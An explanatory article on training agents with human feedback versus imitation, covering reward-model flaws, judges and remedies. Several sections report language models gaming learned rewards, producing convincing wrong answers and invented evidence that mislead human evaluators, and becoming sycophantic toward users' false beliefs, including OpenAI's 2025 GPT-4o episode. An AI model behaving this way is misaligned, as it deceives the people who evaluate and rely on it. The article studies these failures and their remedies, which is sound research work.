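A flawed reward model doesn't always make an agent worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores everything too high by the same amount, which still ranks behaviour perfectly. Errors are dangerous when they favour behaviour the agent can find. The paper also describes 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among a model's outputs. Depending on the conditions, stronger selection can improve quality throughout, reduce it from the start, or change it in one direction and then the other.

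The main remedy is to collect judgements of the new behaviour, as DeepMind did in its second round of tower building. A rater who notices the propped book can mark it as a mistake, and the next reward model will score it lower. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

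Between rounds, researchers can train several reward models and trust them less where they disagree, as they tend to on unfamiliar behaviour. This check won't catch a flaw that all the models learned from the same raters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends also tracking how well the learned reward agrees with an independent measure of quality. If the agreement weakens while the reward rises, researchers have less reason to trust the reward.

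### Answers that convince evaluators

New judgements help only if raters notice what is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes mistakes harder to notice. Their models either answered questions about long stories and gave an argument for each answer, or wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

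For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they computed the reward automatically. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

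| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' outputs were barely more correct, but their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

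The study also tested a method that uses the models' internal activity to detect misleading output. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models in this study.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the story questions. The code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. In 86–88% of cases, the shortened story lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models did not receive the story, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded plausible.

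When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the original restrictions, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The restrictions therefore explain most of the failure to improve, while the other changes seem to have stopped the decline.

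This failed replication covers one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, since the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, because people who judge a model's work often can't check everything.

The original results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on feedback makes models misleading. They are better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its judge can find out the truth, because training can then only make answers more convincing. Giving both the model and the judge the story fixed this problem for the story questions.

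### Approval for agreeing

Raters may also prefer a wrong answer because it agrees with them or with the user. Researchers call a language model *sycophantic* when it endorses a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on preferences makes sycophancy more common.

Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Raters have a modest bias toward the endorsement and prefer it in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.5 under the Bradley–Terry model. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e, or about 2.7, so the model now endorses the belief 40% of the time, twice as often as before.

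Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimisation, a model comes to endorse a false belief more often if endorsements earn more reward on average than corrections, and less often if they earn less. The size of the change also depends on the original model. If it almost never endorses the belief, even a reward biased towards endorsement will make it do so only slightly more often.

One study tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each question, it generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. On those questions, best-of-N sampling from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the mistake. On the rest, it made agreement less likely. The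 same reward model can therefore make a language model more truthful on some subjects and more flattering on others.

Raters might favour answers that agree with a misconception because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer. They didn't test this, but it would matter for products that learn from their own users.

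In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode therefore doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

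The company's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

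Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would bring endorsements back to 20%. They proved that such a penalty prevents any increase in endorsements while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also requires detecting both false beliefs and subtle agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

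### Steps that look like mistakes

A rater can also judge each moment reasonably and still lead the agent away from the goal. DeepMind's team warned that an agent in the Playhouse may learn to avoid a necessary step because raters usually mark it as a mistake.

When the solver is asked to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up anything else is usually a mistake. But if a ball fills the only space on the shelf, the solver has to move the ball first.

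Suppose also that across all the recordings, 95% of the marks for picking up an object nobody asked for are negative, while 90% of the marks for picking up or placing the requested object are positive. If the reward model can't distinguish necessary pickups of an unrequested object from careless ones, and we ignore unmarked moments, the change in utility that best fits the marks is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of marks that are positive. That gives −2.94 for picking up the ball and +2.20 each for picking up and placing the duck.

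An agent that completes the request gets a total of −2.94 + 2.20 + 2.20 = 1.46. An agent that picks up the duck and then stands in front of the full shelf gets 2.20. Stopping halfway gives the higher total even without discounting, so looking further ahead would not solve the problem.

The reward model's input includes the request and the full shelf, so it could learn to treat this case differently if raters recognised in enough episodes that moving the ball was useful. Raters could see how a recording ended, but their instructions did not ask them to reconsider a step in light of the outcome.

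As a remedy, DeepMind's team suggests modelling judgements of longer interactions. In the example, an extra reward of at least 0.75 for a finished request would make completion worthwhile. But judgements of whole interactions provide less frequent feedback. The team did not report how often its agents avoided necessary steps, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

### Tasks that take too long to check

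The Playhouse raters watched five-minute episodes. In May 2026, METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, estimated one model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, meaning that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long.

A person may not need 16 hours to judge such work, since a model can work faster than people and checking is often easier than doing. But if the work produced a 16-hour recording, a person would have to make about 2,700 marks to match the density of marks in the Playhouse episodes. A single judgement at the end would take much less effort but wouldn't show which step went wrong.

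The human tests by Wen and colleagues give some idea of how well people judge under time pressure. Before any reinforcement learning, people with three minutes to check an answer against a long passage were wrong 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Programmers with ten minutes misjudged 31% of programs. These figures depend less on the flaws in the training code than the figures from after reinforcement learning do. For the story questions, the reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. This is the simplest remedy, but it takes more people and more time.

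In *assisted evaluation*, other AI models help the person judging the work. A model can split a task into parts small enough to check, write tests for a program, or point out possible errors in another model's work. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each method is meant to replace a long search for mistakes with a shorter check of specific claims.

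A 2024 paper by Akbir Khan and colleagues states an encouraging result in its title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges in that work could not read the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that these judges had other information to check the arguments against. The reward models in the study by Wen and colleagues had only the argument itself. A persuasive assistant is therefore likely to help most when the person can check its claims.

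Wen and colleagues noted that, apart from an early study of model-written critiques, researchers had seldom tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. Such errors matter most here because training on approval tends to remove the obvious mistakes first. An assistant that makes the same mistakes as the agent could also make the evaluator more confident in a wrong verdict.

### One reward for people who disagree

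Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. When a setter asks for a ball "near" a box, raters can see the same final position and differ on whether it is near enough. In 2020, DeepMind's team counted ties between raters as failures and did not try to separate disagreement about what a request meant from carelessness in watching the recording.

A reward model has the same problem. Suppose 60% of people always want the ball next to the box and 40% always want it inside. A reward model trained on comparisons from a random mixture of these people gives "next to the box" an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. It would learn the same advantage if everyone slightly preferred that position and chose it 60% of the time, so the reward doesn't show whether a large minority wants something else.

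Training can then turn a divided opinion into nearly uniform behaviour. If the agent starts out choosing both positions equally often, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.5 makes it put the ball next to the box 69% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, and the 40% who wanted the ball inside almost never see it put there. A high average approval rate would not reveal this, because it averages over both groups.

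Collecting several judgements of the same episode, and recording who made each one, would help to separate careless errors from differences in taste. Careless errors should vary between viewings, while differences in taste should recur whenever the same people judge similar episodes. The Playhouse marks allow little of this analysis because most episodes had only one rater. Repeated judgements also take time that raters could spend judging new behaviour, which a reward model needs as the agent changes.

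Once the differences are known, an agent can learn a separate reward for each person or group, or ask which position the speaker meant.

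## When human judgement is needed and what can take its place

Human judgements can mislead an agent and are expensive to collect. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that raters have to supply more of them as training goes on. Depending on what the agent lacks, better recordings, corrections, programmed checks and judgements by other models can replace some of the human judgements.

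### Better demonstrations

A researcher can remove bad recordings before cloning. In the earlier book example, 15% of steps were fumbles and 5% took the wrong object. Removing the wrong-object steps leaves 84% clean steps and 16% fumbles. Filtering by success can't remove the fumbles, because those attempts succeed. To remove them, someone has to judge how people did the task as well as whether they finished it.

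Filtering whole episodes wastes a lot of data when tasks are long. If each step has an independent 80% chance of being clean, 41% of four-step episodes are clean throughout, but only about 1% of 20-step episodes are. Judging shorter segments lets the researcher keep more of the data, including the recoveries that a cloned agent needs to learn from.

Filtering by outcome also keeps attempts that succeeded by luck. Suppose half of the people carry a book to the shelf, which works 95% of the time, and half throw it, which works 50% of the time. If the researcher keeps only the successes, throws still make up 34% of the recordings. An agent that copies these recordings succeeds 79% of the time, compared with 73% for the people. An agent that practised with the same success labels as its reward could learn to carry the book every time and reach 95%. Filtering the first agent's attempts and cloning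 again would also help, but each round would close only part of the gap to 95%.

*Quality-conditioned imitation*, the approach behind the advantage-conditioned policies described earlier, trains the agent on every recording, each labelled by quality, so the agent can still learn to walk and grasp from poor ones. But if the policy learns the labelled data perfectly, conditioning it on the "good" label gives the same action probabilities as cloning only the good recordings, so luck affects both methods equally.

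Filters and labels both need a source of judgement. Du and colleagues trained a vision-language model on people's success labels, then used it to pick out the successful episodes among 101,789 human demonstrations of a robot arm inserting and removing gears. Policies cloned from the selected episodes succeeded in 55–75% of 20 trials per task. In a harder test on one task, the success rate was 30% with this filter and 33% with a filter built specially for the task. The published comparison doesn't include a policy cloned from all the demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much either filter helped.

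A model can also filter the agent's own attempts. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a model chose among a robot policy's candidate actions, and the researchers kept 656 attempts verified as successful. Fine-tuning on these raised average success by 9.7% across four simulated tasks. Cloning successful attempts had added nothing in the chess-king experiment described earlier. The results may differ because the model's choices improved the robot's attempts as it made them, so the recordings were better than the policy's usual behaviour.

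An agent that already has broad skills may need very few examples if they are good enough. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA. In 65% of comparisons, people rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43%. These systems started from different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

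Later work supports the idea, with some reservations. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model called s1 on 1,000 worked solutions, and it did well on competition mathematics. But a more capable model had written the solutions, so the method depended on having a good demonstrator. In the Xbox experiment, curated recordings made the agent's behaviour more reliable but less varied. Choosing the examples was a form of judgement in all these cases.

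### Corrections

Filtering can't supply examples from situations that no demonstrator reached. In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell addressed this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The researcher trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, lets it act, and records the situations it gets into. An expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The researcher adds these labelled examples to the original data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats.

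Under suitable conditions, DAgger replaces cloning's εT² bound on lost performance with one that grows with uεT, where u is the most performance that can be lost through one wrong action if the expert acts from then on. In the earlier 600-step example, an agent that never recovered from its first mistake lost about 150 steps on average. An agent that has learned to recover within ten steps loses at most about six on average.

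The labelling is awkward. A Playhouse expert would have to say which way to move the mouse for each of the agent's 15 actions per second, without seeing the effect of any choice. Most robot projects therefore let a person take over instead, as the Playhouse co-pilots did. Taking over feels more natural, but it produces labels only after the person decides to step in, so the few seconds in which the agent began to go wrong have no corrected actions.

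A takeover also requires someone to be watching the robot. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real-world attempts use up time, equipment and energy, and often need people to supervise them or reset the scene. A failed grasp can leave a robot in a position where its original plan no longer works. A correction is most valuable then, because it shows the robot how to recover.

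An agent can't learn more from corrections than the corrector knows. DAgger guarantees performance relative to the expert, not relative to the best possible behaviour. If 60% of people drop a book onto the shelf and the co-pilots do so just as often, the agent will still drop it 60% of the time after any number of rounds. A rater may still notice that laying the book down neatly would have been better, even if they can't do it themselves.

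Language models can also drift away from their training examples. In the Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Harvard researchers compared a small model's outputs with the reference answers it had learned to imitate and found that the mismatch grew as the outputs got longer. They attribute this to imitation training, which doesn't account for how the model's own output changes what it writes next.

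### Rewards that a program can check

If a program can check whether an agent has succeeded, nobody has to watch the agent practise. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for such a check. It must accept only correct answers, checking must take far less work than producing an answer, and an agent trained against the check must not be able to earn reward systematically for wrong answers. The paper argues that only formal proofs, program execution and the rules of games currently meet all three, and claims that human raters, reward models and model judges all fail the third condition if optimisation is strong enough. That claim may be too sweeping, because some flawed reward models still rank behaviour correctly, and researchers can collect new judgements as the agent changes.

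In seven of the nine Atari games described earlier, agents trained on the real score did better than agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons. The real score also takes no human effort to check, however long the agent plays. Final answers in mathematics are similarly easy to check when the correct answer is known.

Code falls between these cases and ordinary requests. Running a program reliably shows whether it passes a test, but not whether the test covers what the user wanted. For example, the two easy tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward left out much of the task.

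Household tasks have even more of these gaps, which is one reason the Playhouse agent with programmed rewards did poorly on people's own requests. Gao and colleagues describe a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a certain place. The robot may complete every washing movement and still leave the cup dirty, so a check would need a separate way to observe whether the cup is clean.

Narrow requirements are easier to check. In *SafeStage* (2026), automatic evaluators judged whether simulated robots had broken a safety requirement written for each task, and people judged videos of the same 240 attempts. The evaluators caught 98.8% of the violations people reported, and people agreed with 95.8% of the violations the evaluators reported. *SafeStage* doesn't treat the human labels as perfect, because brief contacts and small movements are hard to see on video. For such details, a programmed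 check in a simulator could be more reliable than a person, but someone still has to decide which requirements matter.

### Models as judges

Another option is to ask a large model whether an attempt succeeded. The model needs no separate program for each task, because it can read the request and use what it learned from text and images that people produced. Researchers have good reason to want this, since teams typically compare robot policies on 20 to 30 real trials each, too few to tell the policies apart with statistical confidence (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026, *FailBench*).

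The table gives the judges' balanced accuracy. Guessing scores 50%, and people scored about 88% in the Playhouse.

| Judge | What it judged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' vision-language model | New agents on familiar Playhouse tasks | 85% |
| The same model | Unfamiliar Playhouse tasks | 59% |
| Best of 13 models in *FailBench* | Robot attempts from many sources | 77% |
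| Best score of any model in *FailBench* | Assembly that depends on contact | At most 60% |

Du and colleagues found that starting from a general model helped, but only to a point. On unfamiliar tasks, their vision-language model scored 59%, while a network built specially for the Playhouse did no better than guessing. When they moved the camera in the gear tasks, the vision-language model lost fewer than ten percentage points, compared with between 12 and 48 for the specialised judges. Neither kind of judge could replace people for new household requests.

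*FailBench* tested newer models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally, whereas many earlier tests relied on staged or edited failures. The models did best when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved, and worst when they had to see whether two parts had made contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success, and more reasoning didn't help. Cropping the images to the relevant area improved the best model by about two points.

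Training a judge on robot failures didn't solve the problem. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialised judges directly with their base models, and all five scored lower. One of them, RoboReward-8B, scored 62%. But rewards from a RoboReward model had improved a real robot arm's performance, so a judge can be useful on some tasks and still transfer poorly to others.

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, found a similar pattern with a judge trained on 52,598 robot episodes. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on new attempts by the same type of robot. On robots and laboratories absent from its training data, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89.0% of the time. Its base model did so 90.0% of the time, so the extra training had not helped there.

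The direction of a judge's errors also matters. In *OSCAR* (2026), a vision-language model agreed with people on 78 of 100 robot clips. It recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes, the opposite of the bias in *FailBench*. If a researcher used this judge to filter attempts for cloning, 87% of the attempts that passed would be real successes when the robot succeeds half the time. When the robot succeeds only 10% of the time, just 42% would be, because failures far outnumber successes and a tenth of them still pass. The same judge can therefore be a good filter late in training but a poor one early on, when the robot rarely succeeds.

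An imperfect judge also makes extra practice less valuable. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a judge whose scores correlated 0.5 with true quality picked the attempt it scored highest out of 4,096, and achieved 50.2% of the gain a perfect judge would have. If quality follows a normal distribution, a perfect judge could get the same gain from fewer than 20 attempts. This kind of error is mild, because the simulated attempts were not adapted to exploit the judge.

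For text, people can write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain, and a model can apply it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains language models on comparisons made this way, for writing that no program can check. The smallest trained model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat its untrained version in 54.6% of comparisons, and the win rate rose steadily with size to 75.2% at 14 billion parameters. A win rate depends on who judges the comparisons, so it doesn't by itself show that the judge agrees with people.

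The judge may need to be more capable than the agent. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a judge with 32 billion parameters helped train an agent with 1.7 billion. When the researchers used a judge the same size as the agent, training the judge first gave the agent no additional improvement. A developer who already has the most capable model available can't count on finding a better one to judge it.

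Model judges therefore reduce the human work but don't eliminate it, because people still write the rubrics and label a sample to test the judge. With 100 labelled clips, 78% agreement has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the sample provides little evidence about how the judge performs on other robots or tasks.

### When judging is easier than doing

A person can often tell that a tower is stable without being able to build one. Researchers call this difference in difficulty a *generation–verification gap*. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this gap to explain why training a reward model and then having the policy practise against it often works better than training the policy directly on people's preferences.

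This advantage is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about what people want than the preferences it learned from. When the agent practises, the reward model scores its new attempts, but no person adds a new judgement. The usual argument for practice is that agents learn to recover from their mistakes. This argument applies less obviously to a language model, which normally can't delete a word it has already written.

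Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the extra stage makes no difference. Suppose the reward of a complete answer ξ is the sum of the log-probabilities that a policy π gave to its words:

$$r_\pi(\xi)=\sum_h \ln \pi(a_h\mid s_h)$$

In this formula, a_h is the word at position h, and s is the prompt and everything written before that word. A researcher could fit this reward to people's preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, then train a new policy to maximise reward plus entropy. The best new policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. For this reward, e^r is the probability that π gave the answer, so the training returns π. The researcher could have fitted π to the preferences directly. The proof assumes that optimisation is perfect and that every reward the model can represent corresponds to a policy in this way.

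Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches by training small language models to summarise Reddit posts, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) for both. In the direct version, the policy learned from the original preferences. In the practice version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy learned from the best and the worst. The reward model had learned from the same preferences and started from the same network. As judged by GPT-4o, practice raised the win rate by about 10 to 12 percentage points, however much of the preference data the researchers used.

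Neither extra training nor a different optimiser could explain the gap, because both versions made the same number of training updates with the same settings. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for practice barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier. The gain also persisted when the preferences covered a narrower range of summaries.

Their own explanation is that a reward model can be simpler than a good policy and therefore needs less data. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to recognise whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction. Once the reward model has learned its simple rule, the policy can learn the directions through practice, without further judgements from people. In direct training, the policy has to learn them all from the preferences.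 In support of this explanation, much smaller reward models chose among summaries about as well as large ones.

The explanation predicts that practice will stop helping when judging is as hard as doing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, so that writing one needed almost no planning. Practice then raised the win rate by only about one point. Second, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which counts how many words match a reference summary in the same order. A judge of this score has to know the reference, and a policy that knows the reference can write it. Practice didn't help here either, although further direct training improved the score slightly.

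These tests are well controlled, but they cover only one task and small models, and they compare two ways of using preferences, not feedback with imitation. A theoretical result by Amrith Setlur and colleagues, restated in *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), addresses imitation more directly. When experts solve a problem in varied but correct ways, an imitator's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the amount of data. The shortfall of an agent trained with a learned judge shrinks as 1/n. A hundred times more data would reduce the imitator's shortfall at most tenfold and the other agent's a hundredfold. In the Playhouse, a cloned agent has to learn how often people walk around each side of a table, while a judge only has to detect whether the book arrives.

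Along with the reasons given earlier, the theory might also help to explain why feedback improved the Playhouse agent's movement more than its speech. Recognising a finished tower is much easier than building it, whereas someone who can judge whether "blue" is the right answer to a question about a sofa can almost certainly answer the question too.

### Objections to the theory

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a judge, but it usually ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues see this as a sign that the policy has the harder task of learning to produce good answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this account.

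Razin and colleagues tested that idea on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. A policy used as a judge identified the correct route in 99.3% of new comparisons, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it couldn't produce any correct routes. They also proved that a policy can become an accurate judge while its chance of producing a correct answer stays very low.

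They attribute the weaker judging to wording instead. Raising the reward for one answer may not raise it for a differently worded answer with the same meaning. In their experiments, policies used as judges were less accurate than separate reward models when the answers were paraphrased or translated, but at least as accurate when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

This could also explain the ROUGE-L result, because a judge that relies on exact words should do well on a score that counts them, but it explains the two-word result less easily. Razin and colleagues measured how accurately models rank answers, not how much a policy improves with practice, so their results weaken one piece of evidence for the theory without refuting it.

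*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) offers another explanation. It shows that either approach can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent the right solution. The supporting experiments were also small.

The advantage of practice may shrink as models grow. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code, either from fixed comparisons or by practising on fresh attempts. The models that practised scored 23.27 points higher at 1.5 billion parameters, but only 6.65 points higher at 14 billion.

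### Where imitation does as well

Reinforcement learning adds little when its reward contains nothing beyond the demonstrations. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained language models to write out their reasoning before answering, and rewarded reasoning that made a reference answer more probable. On questions with long answers that no program could check, this did about as well as imitating the reference answers. On questions with checkable answers, it matched or beat rewarding correct answers. Good reference answers were already available for both kinds of question, and the training needed no human ratings.

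Imitation also works well when the demonstrator makes few mistakes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that the demonstrator is often an algorithm that is reliable but slow, or limited to small problems. A network that imitates it can respond much faster and can handle larger problems than the algorithm could in practice. The aim here is to produce good solutions with less computation, so it doesn't matter that the imitator isn't designed to find better ones.

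### Matching the remedy to the failure

When an agent often fails to put a book on a shelf, an easy first step is to check the recordings of people doing the task. If a minority of people made the same mistake, the agent has probably copied it. If most people did, the agent has picked up a shared habit, which low-temperature sampling would make more frequent.

If nobody in the recordings made that mistake, a researcher can start the agent from a recorded position just in front of the shelf. Success from there suggests that the agent can shelve books but drifts off course on the way, while repeated failure suggests that it never learned to shelve them. If raters who watch the same attempt disagree about whether it succeeded, the request may be unclear.

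An agent can have several of these problems at once, and its weaknesses change as it improves. The table lists what is missing in each case and how to supply it.

| Cause of failure | Missing information | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Copied error | Which recorded behaviour was good | Filter or label the recordings; low-temperature sampling may be enough if errors are rare |
| Shared bad habit | That a less common way is better | Human evaluations, or a programmed check if someone can state the standard exactly |
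| Distribution shift | What to do in situations the agent reaches by its own actions | Corrections, or practice with a reliable reward; adversarial imitation can also bring the agent back to familiar situations |
| Missing skill | What a successful attempt looks like | New demonstrations; practice with a reward if the agent already succeeds occasionally |
| Unclear goal | What this particular person wants | A question to the person, or that person's own judgements |
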